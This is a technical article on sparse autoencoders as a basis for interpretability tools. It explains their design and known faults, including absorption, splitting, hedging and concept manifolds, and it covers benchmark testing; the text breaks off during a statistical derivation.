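# How far interpretability tools can rely on sparse autoencoder features

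## What a sparse autoencoder supplies to an interpretability tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output, call each direction a feature and the full set a dictionary. They hope that each feature matches one concept, such as a language, a famous person or a bug in a line of code. Several kinds of interpretability tool use these features, and a fault in the dictionary becomes a fault in the tool. Monitors raise an alarm when a chosen feature becomes active, circuit tracers follow a computation from feature to feature, steering methods push a feature up or down to change what the model does, and comparison methods look for features that one model has and another lacks.

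### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds, at each layer, a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at a single token. Both read the stream and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

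$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream after the attention module has written to it. The activation at any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have added.

Many neurons, the individual units inside a network's MLP blocks, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Reading a network one neuron at a time therefore often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

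The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a layer has only one number in which to store two independent concepts, each of which occurs on 1% of tokens. The network can write +1 for concept A and −1 for concept B. A readout that treats positive values as A and negative values as B is wrong only when both concepts occur together, which happens on one token in 10,000. A purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. The scheme therefore requires sparse concepts and a readout that can apply some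 kind of threshold. An SAE assumes that concepts are sparse, and it applies a threshold when it reads them.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap. Barez and colleagues also point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Researchers now dispute the superposition hypothesis itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

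### From activation to coefficients and back

Bricken and colleagues brought SAEs to wide attention in 2023 with a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the output of its 512 neurons. Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The basic design has changed little since. An SAE has an encoder, a selection rule and a decoder:

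$$a = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad c = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation. The encoder gives each feature a score, a. The selection rule σ turns most of the scores into zeros and leaves the coefficients, c. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its coefficient and adds the results up, which yields the reconstruction x̂. A feature thus has three parts: an encoder row that decides when it is active, a decoder direction that it contributes, and a coefficient that says how much. Training minimises

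$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(c)$$

The reconstruction term penalises whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The sparsity term S penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how much S counts relative to reconstruction. No term in the formula rewards features for matching concepts, but researchers hope that training a dictionary to be both accurate and sparse will produce features that do.

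Four selection rules cover most published dictionaries:

- ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores on each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more features than others.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that training learns for each feature.

The newer rules address a defect in the original one. ReLU dictionaries use the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients, because a plain count of active features provides no gradient for training. But the L1 penalty also pushes down the coefficients of features that are plainly present, so they come out too low. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) notes that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also shrinks the penalty, without changing the reconstruction or the set of active features. Researchers usually prevent this by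 holding every decoder direction at length one. TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty and fix the number of active features, while JumpReLU penalises the count itself using an approximate gradient. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the batch rule with a single global threshold after training, so that a token's coefficients no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

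In an invented example, a model has three-dimensional activations, and its sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of four features, both biases at zero, and TopK with k = 2. The model's activation on the word "short" is x = (3.2, 2, 4).

| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts with S | (1, 0, −0.75) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| adjective | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
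| the word "short" | (0, 0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |
| past-tense verb | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −4.4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 2, 4). The reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves out, is x − x̂ = (0.2, 0, 0). ReLU would also have kept the score of 0.2 and reconstructed the activation exactly, but with three active features instead of two. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 would have given the same result as TopK. BatchTopK would have kept or dropped the 0.2 depending on the scores of the other tokens in the batch.

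Researchers usually describe a dictionary's performance with two numbers, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the number of features active at once, which is two in the example. Papers normally report its average over many tokens. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, calculated as one minus the ratio of mean squared error to total variance. For the single activation above, the squared error is 0.04 against a squared length of 30.24, so the dictionary misses about 0.1%. Real dictionaries miss far more, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

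Neither number measures how much the missing part matters to the model. One way to measure that is to replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single SAE of that period into the residual stream usually reduced a model's next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve for a given model is hard. Still, a loss anywhere near that size is too large to ignore.

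### What a tool takes from the dictionary

A tool usually uses only part of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and it relies on up to four things: a feature's coefficient, its decoder direction, the label someone has given it, and the assumption that the reconstruction error can be ignored. Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

A monitor takes a positive coefficient to mean that a concept is present and zero to mean that it is absent. This reading fails for the word "short" in the invented dictionary. The activation has a component of 3.2 along the "starts with S" direction, but that feature's coefficient is zero because the "short" feature's direction already carries most of that component. A monitor that counted words beginning with S would miss "short", and its output would not show the omission. Real dictionaries have the same fault, known as absorption, which Barez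 and colleagues illustrate with this same pair of features.

To steer a model with a feature, the user adds the feature's decoder direction to the activation, or fixes its coefficient at some value, and expects the model's behaviour to change in line with the concept. But training on squared reconstruction error favours dictionaries that cover directions along which activations vary a lot, whether or not the model makes much use of them. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE placed 593 features around one high-variance direction. When the experimenters replaced the activation's value along that direction with its value on other inputs, on every token after the first, the model's output barely changed. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations placed two features there. Someone who steered strongly with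 one of the 593 features could see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept in the feature's label.

The label is usually a short phrase that a person or a language model writes after looking at the texts on which the feature's coefficient is highest. People may be too quick to find themes in such lists. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. So if an auditor searches a dictionary for "deception" and finds a feature whose top twenty texts all involve lying, this is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature represents deception.

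Reconstruction error is a problem when a tool analyses x̂ but draws conclusions about x. The clearest measurement comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers replace a model's MLP blocks with sparse dictionaries so that they can follow the computation feature by feature. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, replacing every MLP output with its reconstruction left the most likely next token unchanged on only about half of the test prompts. On the other half, explaining the replacement's computation would explain a prediction that the original model never made. Researchers who use circuit tracing therefore add correction terms for the error on each prompt, which restores the match but leaves part of the computation that no features explain.

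### Related dictionaries and simpler methods

The dictionaries used in circuit tracing are transcoders. An SAE takes an activation and tries to return the same activation. A transcoder takes the input of a network layer, usually an MLP block, and tries to predict that layer's output through a sparse set of features:

$$x_{out} \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b_{dec}, \qquad c = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x_{in} + b_{enc})$$

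The reason for the change is that an SAE describes a layer's activations but not how the layer computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a typical SAE feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature back through an MLP block yields an unmanageably large circuit. A transcoder replaces the block with one sparse step. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained jointly on the activations of several layers or several models. It computes one shared set of coefficients and gives each layer or model its own decoder directions, so a user can check whether a feature is present in one model and missing from another. Both designs keep the encoder, the selection rule and the decoder, and a tool built on either depends on the same four things as a tool built on an SAE.

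Two much simpler methods also turn activations into directions, which makes them natural baselines for an SAE. A linear probe is a classifier of the form w·x + b, fitted to activations labelled as containing or lacking a concept. Difference in means requires no fitting and simply subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Both methods require the user to name the concept in advance and collect examples of it, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Shi and colleagues note that a broad range of properties can be read linearly even from randomly initialised networks.

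### Why no answer key exists

Researchers could check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by comparing it with a list of the concepts the model actually uses and their directions. They have this list for a toy model because they wrote it, but nobody has one for a trained language model. More computing power would not produce one, because the activations alone do not determine which concepts belong on it.

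The invented dictionary shows why. If we replace the "short" direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) with (0, 0, 1), the new dictionary still reconstructs (3, 2, 4) exactly, with coefficients of 3 on "starts with S", 2 on "adjective" and 4 on the new feature. The "starts with S" feature is now active on "short", as a user would want. The sparsity term in training favors the original dictionary because it needs two features instead of three, but this carries no information about the model. Researchers call this the problem of identifiability. Classical theory guarantees that dictionary learning finds the true directions when they are close enough to perpendicular. But Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, and with heavy overlap several sparse combinations can produce the same activation.

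A sparse autoencoder's list of features might not have the right form to describe a model's concepts. A model may use concepts that people have no words for, and some representations do not correspond to a single direction. For example, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, although others dispute how to interpret this. The size of a dictionary does not show how many concepts a model uses, because the trainer chooses it. About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

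The closest available substitute for a set of known correct features covers one narrow task. Makelov and colleagues (2025), in work that Shi and colleagues review, studied a task in which the small model GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the correct person's name. Earlier circuit analysis had established which attributes of the sentence matter, so they could build a reference dictionary from the average activation for each value of each attribute. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences came close to this reference in tests of what each dictionary could preserve, remove and edit. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though they also received less tuning. Most published dictionaries are trained on general text, and nobody has done the circuit analysis needed to build such a reference for most of the concepts that a safety monitor would look for.

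## How a learned dictionary departs from the model's concepts

Researchers have no list of a language model's concepts to check a dictionary against, so they study the faults of dictionaries in toy models, or with concepts simple enough to label automatically, such as the first letter of a word. Most of the faults they have found are systematic, because a dictionary that departs from the concepts in certain ways often gets a lower loss than one that matches them. In those cases, training for longer or on more text moves the dictionary towards the fault.

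### Absorption

Suppose a model stores a general concept, the parent, along a direction p and a more specific one, the child, along a direction c. Both directions have length one, they are perpendicular, and the child never occurs without the parent. For example, the parent could be "starts with S" and the child the word "short". On a token with both concepts, the activation is p + c. A dictionary with one feature for each concept reconstructs it with two active features, each with a coefficient of 1, so L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2. If the second feature instead has the merged direction (p + c)/√2, it reconstructs the activation exactly on its own with a coefficient of √2, so L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. Tokens with only the parent have the same L0 and L1 in both dictionaries. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss, and its parent feature is inactive on every token that contains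 the child.

For this to work, the encoder has to switch the parent feature off when c is present. Encoder rows of p − c for the parent and √2·c for the child do this. On p alone, the parent scores 1 and the child scores 0. On p + c, the parent scores 0 and the child scores √2. The parent's encoder row then has a negative component along c that its decoder direction lacks, and the child's decoder direction has a component along p that its encoder row lacks. The invented dictionary for "short" had the same kind of mismatch, with −0.75 in the encoder row for "starts with S".

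Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the fault and showed that training can slide into it gradually. They considered encoder rows p − δc and c with decoder directions p and c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Every dictionary in this family reconstructs perfectly, and the expected L1 penalty is

$$P(\text{parent alone}) + (2-\delta)\,P(\text{parent and child})$$

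which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. Holding it at length one changes the cost of a token with both concepts to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. As Shi and colleagues point out, the argument covers a single family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

The idea came from an experiment on real dictionaries. Chanin's team prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to name the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the model, for the feature whose encoder row was closest to each probe. No dictionary did as well as the probes. In one layer 3 dictionary, the "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is best),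 but it was inactive on the token "short", even though the model could name that token's first letter.

A feature for the word "short" was active instead of the main "starts with S" feature. Its decoder direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe direction as the main feature's, but its coefficient was about five times the main feature's usual value, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as the main feature usually did. Setting that coefficient to zero cut the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6, while zeroing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When the experimenters removed the probe direction from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was using first-letter information that the "starts with S" feature did not capture.

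Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The average rate reached about 35% of the cases that the probe classified correctly, and it rose with width and sparsity. They consider their count conservative because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the parent feature is weakly active. But they set the thresholds for counting a case by hand and did not estimate false positives. They also tested only one spelling task, so the 35% is not an estimate for a concept such as deception.

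Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the parent's strength varied from input to input, the parent feature became weak before it became inactive:

| True value of parent | True value of child | Coefficient of parent feature | Coefficient of child feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

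The hierarchy does not have to be strict either. When 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent feature's coefficient still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

The asymmetry between the encoder and decoder is one sign of absorption, but it can have other causes. A more direct sign is that a feature's misses cluster on a few specific words or subtopics, each of which activates its own feature. A wider dictionary makes absorption worse because it contains more of these specific features. More data doesn't help, because absorption occurs in the calculation above even though it uses exact probabilities. Some changes to the objective reduce absorption, but they have a drawback discussed under hedging.

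*HiPACE* (2026) uses the same name for a related fault in which the children disappear into the parent. Here a dictionary spends a feature on what a family of concepts shares (fruit) and drops what distinguishes the members (apple, banana, pear). Suppose k children are active and each adds a component of size α. One shared feature costs λ in sparsity and leaves an error of α²k, while k separate features cost λk and leave no error. The shared code is cheaper once

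$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.375. Lowering the sparsity weight λ can fix this fault, but it does not fix the gaps in a parent feature, because absorbing the parent adds no reconstruction error and so reduces the training loss at any λ above zero.

### Splitting

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of a smaller dictionary's broad one. For example, a "maths" feature may become "algebra" and "geometry". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes splitting from absorption by the set of inputs on which each feature is active. After a split, the narrow features' sets barely overlap, and together they cover the broad feature's set. Under absorption, the parent feature remains but is inactive on some inputs that belong to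 the child concept.

Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". They regard splits like this as mostly harmless, because a user can find both halves and combine them. To test for a split, they train a probe on the single best feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. They found more splits in dictionaries with lower L0.

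A larger dictionary may split a feature even when the model has no finer concepts to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, for which the correct dictionary had two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower combined loss than the best two-feature dictionary for nearly every sparsity weight they tried. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a concept with only two values, the order of two names in a sentence, spread over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

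Dictionaries can also learn features for combinations of unrelated concepts. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature in place of separate "red" and "triangle" features. This reduces the sparsity penalty by the same amount as absorption, since one feature with an activation of 1.41 replaces two with activations of 1. But ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 separate features, compared with 100 for all their combinations, so a dictionary must be wide enough to have spare features before it can benefit.

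Feature splitting has no natural stopping point. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed a dictionary of unlimited width under the L1 penalty. If two features with different directions are active on one activation, a new feature pointing at that activation reconstructs it equally well with a lower penalty. The best very wide dictionary can therefore give each training example its own feature, except that examples in the same direction from the decoder bias can share one, and examples very close to the bias need none. Greater width allows more splitting and more varied data supplies more directions, so neither removes the incentive to split. A new objective can preserve general features by imposing a hierarchy, as Tree SAE does. But, as Shi and colleagues note of a similar design, a hierarchy imposed by the trainer is not evidence that the model uses one.

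### Hedging

A dictionary with too few features to give each concept its own has a different problem, because a single feature can mix concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained dictionaries with a single feature on toy activations containing two concepts. In one run, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on a fifth of those. Ideally, the feature would have pointed only along the parent's direction, p, but its component along the child's direction, c, was about a quarter as large as its component along p.

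A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Ignore the biases and let the coefficient be the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction. The direction with the least squared error is then the leading eigenvector of

$$E[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's diagonal entries give how often each concept occurs, and its other entries give how often the two occur together. Its top eigenvector contains 0.24 units of the child direction c for each unit of the parent direction p. Using this eigenvector instead of p alone reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.038, so the reconstruction term is enough to cause hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging here, because the child only occurs when the parent feature is already active.

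When two concepts were negatively correlated, the feature picked up a negative component of the missing one, and more sparsity again did not help. When they were positively correlated but each could occur alone, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When they were independent, the feature was correct, but the decoder bias absorbed part of the missing concept.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old features had been carrying parts of concepts that the new ones represent, their decoder directions should shift along the new directions by more than chance. This shift appeared in Gemma-2-2B at every width from 128 to 65,536 features. It was largest at 4,096 features and below, and fell steeply with width. In a separate case, they added one feature, which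 responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that changed most was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for those links.

Unlike absorption, which affects the encoder row and decoder direction unevenly, hedging affects both in roughly the same way. Without this clue, a user who has no labels would see only a feature with a plausible main theme and some noise. A wider dictionary reduces hedging, but more data doesn't, because the mixture is optimal for the true frequencies. Waiting for a dictionary wide enough to hold every concept is unrealistic, since even very large ones leave some out (mostly rare ones, judging by tests on synthetic data).

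Widening a dictionary thus reduces hedging but increases absorption. This trade-off also limits the best-known remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of a dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Hedging occurs in the smallest parts because they are in effect very narrow dictionaries.

Shi and colleagues point out that models themselves sometimes merge correlated concepts, so a mixed feature can be accurate. A dictionary that reproduces such a merger describes the model correctly, even though it disagrees with a human list of concepts. An experimenter can distinguish these mergers from the dictionary's own errors in a toy model, but in a language model this takes evidence about how the model uses the feature's direction.

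### The wrong number of active features

A dictionary with room for every concept can still mix concepts together if its L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with 50 toy concepts, of which an average of 11 were present in each input. Dictionaries with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. With an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture.

A low L0 fails for much the same reason that narrow dictionaries hedge. If an input contains 11 concepts and the dictionary may use only five features, each active feature reduces the error further by including pieces of concepts that usually accompany its own, and negative pieces of concepts that rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature with a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter". At L0 = 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, against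 4.88 for the correct dictionary. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a smaller toy model with a true L0 of 2, they started training from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved away from that solution.

This undermines the common practice of choosing between dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Below the true L0, that comparison would lead researchers to reject a perfect dictionary.

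Their suggested check needs no labels. Mixed features share components, so their decoder directions become more similar to one another. A trainer can compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features,

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

for dictionaries of n features trained at several values of L0. In the toy model the average was lowest at the true value. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and dictionaries near that point also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

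The figure of 200 is not a general recommendation. For Gemma the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and the authors trust the check more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. In the first-letter experiments, F1 peaked at a lower L0, about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Those experiments used other dictionaries and a single task, so the results don't contradict each other, but a setting that suits most concepts may not suit the one a tool needs. There may be no setting that suits all features, since at an L0 of 750 some features in a Gemma dictionary appeared cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed.

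Unlike absorption, this fault can be fixed directly by changing the training settings. Toy dictionaries that started with L0 too high learned the right features once it was lowered to the correct value. Those that started with L0 too low kept many wrong features even after it was corrected. More width or data would not have helped, since the toy dictionaries already had enough of both. The selection rule also matters. JumpReLU dictionaries trained with a recent method from Anthropic settled near the true L0 for a wide range of sparsity weights, and they degraded less than BatchTopK dictionaries when L0 was high.

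### Curved concepts

The discussion of faults so far assumes that each concept is a single direction. Some concepts vary continuously, and the activations for their values lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, colour, age, dates and days of the week. The shapes matter to the model's behaviour, because moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly.

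Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius one in a plane. An ideal dictionary might represent them with a few features that span the plane, using the coefficients as coordinates. But a day halfway between two perpendicular features requires a coefficient of 0.71 on each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41, while a single feature that points straight at the day has a penalty of 1. If the dictionary is wide enough, the L1 penalty therefore favors a separate detector for each stretch of the curve.

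Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own region. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they selected features one at a time and measured how well the selected features reconstructed the shape. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features needed to span the shape, which means real dictionaries show dilution. For the concept of years, most dictionaries had some features that were active every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

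A family of features with narrow, neighbouring labels, such as one for each weekday, is the sign of a curved concept. Comparing decoder directions is a poor way to find the members of a family, because features that detect different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Statistics on which features are active together worked better. The most elaborate version estimates a direct coupling between each pair of features after allowing for how often each is active. Positive couplings indicate capture, negative ones indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. This method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers still call such regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the statistics.

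A wider dictionary can divide the curve into more pieces, and more data doesn't change what the training objective rewards. The researchers conclude that the field needs an objective for finding shapes directly, but they don't propose one. They also suggest that curved concepts may partly explain why different random seeds produce different features, since many ways of dividing a curve reconstruct it about equally well.

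### Faults as properties of the best dictionary

Dorrell derives several of these faults from a single question: what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it would lower its loss? The analysis covers L1 dictionaries with non-negative coefficients and decoder directions of length one, and it assumes that the encoder can produce the best possible coefficients. One result concerns any two features i and j, provided that both are inactive on at least one token:

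$$1-\cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{\max\{c_j : c_i = 0\}}{\text{mean}(c_j)}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, and the numerator is feature j's highest coefficient on tokens where feature i is inactive. The right-hand side therefore measures how strongly j can occur without i.

If feature i is "dog" and feature j is "labrador", the labrador feature is never active while an accurate dog feature is inactive, because every labrador is a dog. The right-hand side is then zero, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both an accurate dog feature and a distinct labrador feature. It can have a separate feature for each breed, which is called splitting, or it can narrow "dog" to "dog of no breed that has its own feature", which is called absorption. This result goes further than the proof by Chanin's team because it rules out the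 accurate pair for any angle between the directions.

A parallel condition applies to concepts the dictionary leaves out. If it has a dog feature but leaves "labrador" in the reconstruction error, an optimal dog feature must include part of the labrador direction. Chanin's team found this effect, called hedging, in toy models. The theory also explains why Sun and colleagues found that features active on 10 to 50% of tokens in Gemma 2 dictionaries came in pairs with opposite decoder directions. If a quantity is away from its minimum more than half the time, training loss is lowest when two opposing features encode it. Such a pair may therefore represent opposite ends of a single concept.

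Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a public dictionary of 24,576 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On OpenWebText, the web pages the dictionary was trained on, none of the 14 million pairs of common features violated the condition. A looser definition of "common" extended the test to 77 million pairs, again without a violation. By this measure, training had worked, and the dictionary was consistent with an optimum of its objective. This is evidence against the idea that better optimisation will remove absorption.

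The result changed on unfamiliar data. French and German Wikipedia and computer code produced violations, while C4 (another web collection), English Wikipedia and the Pile (a mixed collection of text) produced none. One feature normally responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it was active so widely that English grammar features, such as one for "as" and "like", were active only alongside it. In English the grammar features had almost always been active without it, so the apparent hierarchy came from the change of data. In Python code, a feature that had responded to islands and beaches in the training text was active only alongside a feature for stray spaces.

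Applying the same dictionary to other layers on familiar text gave a similar but less regular pattern:

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Failing the test is much stronger evidence of a problem than passing it is of a sound dictionary. At layer 7 the unexplained variance had doubled with no violations, and at layer 10 there were only three violations even though the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average. This is partly because one token with the child active and the parent inactive can be enough for a pair to pass. The evidence also comes from a small, old model and from L1 dictionaries. Still, the French and Python examples are a serious warning that a label written from English examples can be wrong on other text, even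 when the dictionary hasn't changed.

This is the one fault for which different training data is the natural remedy. The better results of task-specific dictionaries on Makelov and colleagues' name-completion task also suggest that such data helps. Training on the kind of text that a tool will read should help the dictionary meet its objective again, but it would not remove the absorption and splitting that the objective itself rewards. If retraining is too expensive, the user should at least check the labels again on French text or source code before relying on them there.

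## Testing a dictionary before building on it

Tool builders usually start with a few public dictionaries and must decide whether any is good enough. Researchers have no list of the model's concepts to check a dictionary against, so they score it on tasks that a good dictionary should do well. They can use these scores to spot broken dictionaries and large differences in quality, but rarely to tell similar dictionaries apart, and some partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones.

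### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, assembled the suite of tests that most researchers now use. It has eight parts.

| Test | Procedure | What a good score is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Core measures | Compute L0, explained variance and the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted | The dictionary keeps what the model needs |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on the k features that best separate two kinds of text | A few features are enough to detect a concept |
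| Automated interpretability | One language model labels a feature, and another uses the label to predict which texts activate it | The labels fit the features |
| Absorption | Count words on which a first-letter feature is wrongly inactive while another feature carries its direction | General features have few gaps |
| RAVEL | Copy selected coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check that the model changes the country but not the language | Different facts have different features |
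| Unlearning | Fix biology features at negative values | A user can remove hazardous knowledge and little else |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Remove gender features from a biased classifier of professions | Gender and profession have different features |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Remove the features for one class and check the classifiers for the others | Each class has its own features |

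For SCR, the experimenters train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it can use either gender or profession. They then set the N features most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this restores:

$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{removed} - A_{biased}}{A_{ideal} - A_{biased}}$$

If the biased classifier gets 60% right, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5. TPP doesn't need biased data. It uses a separate classifier for each of several professions and removes the N features that matter most to one classifier. It then takes the drop in that classifier's accuracy and subtracts the average drop in the others.

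In their 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs. Two of those five tests, SCR and TPP, have since turned out to be the weakest in the suite.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's scores, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The audit left out absorption, which diagnoses one fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, changing only the test's own random choices, so any spread in the scores was noise.

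Suppose a user scores two dictionaries once each. If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two has standard deviation σ√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate, s, of σ, so the 95% threshold comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

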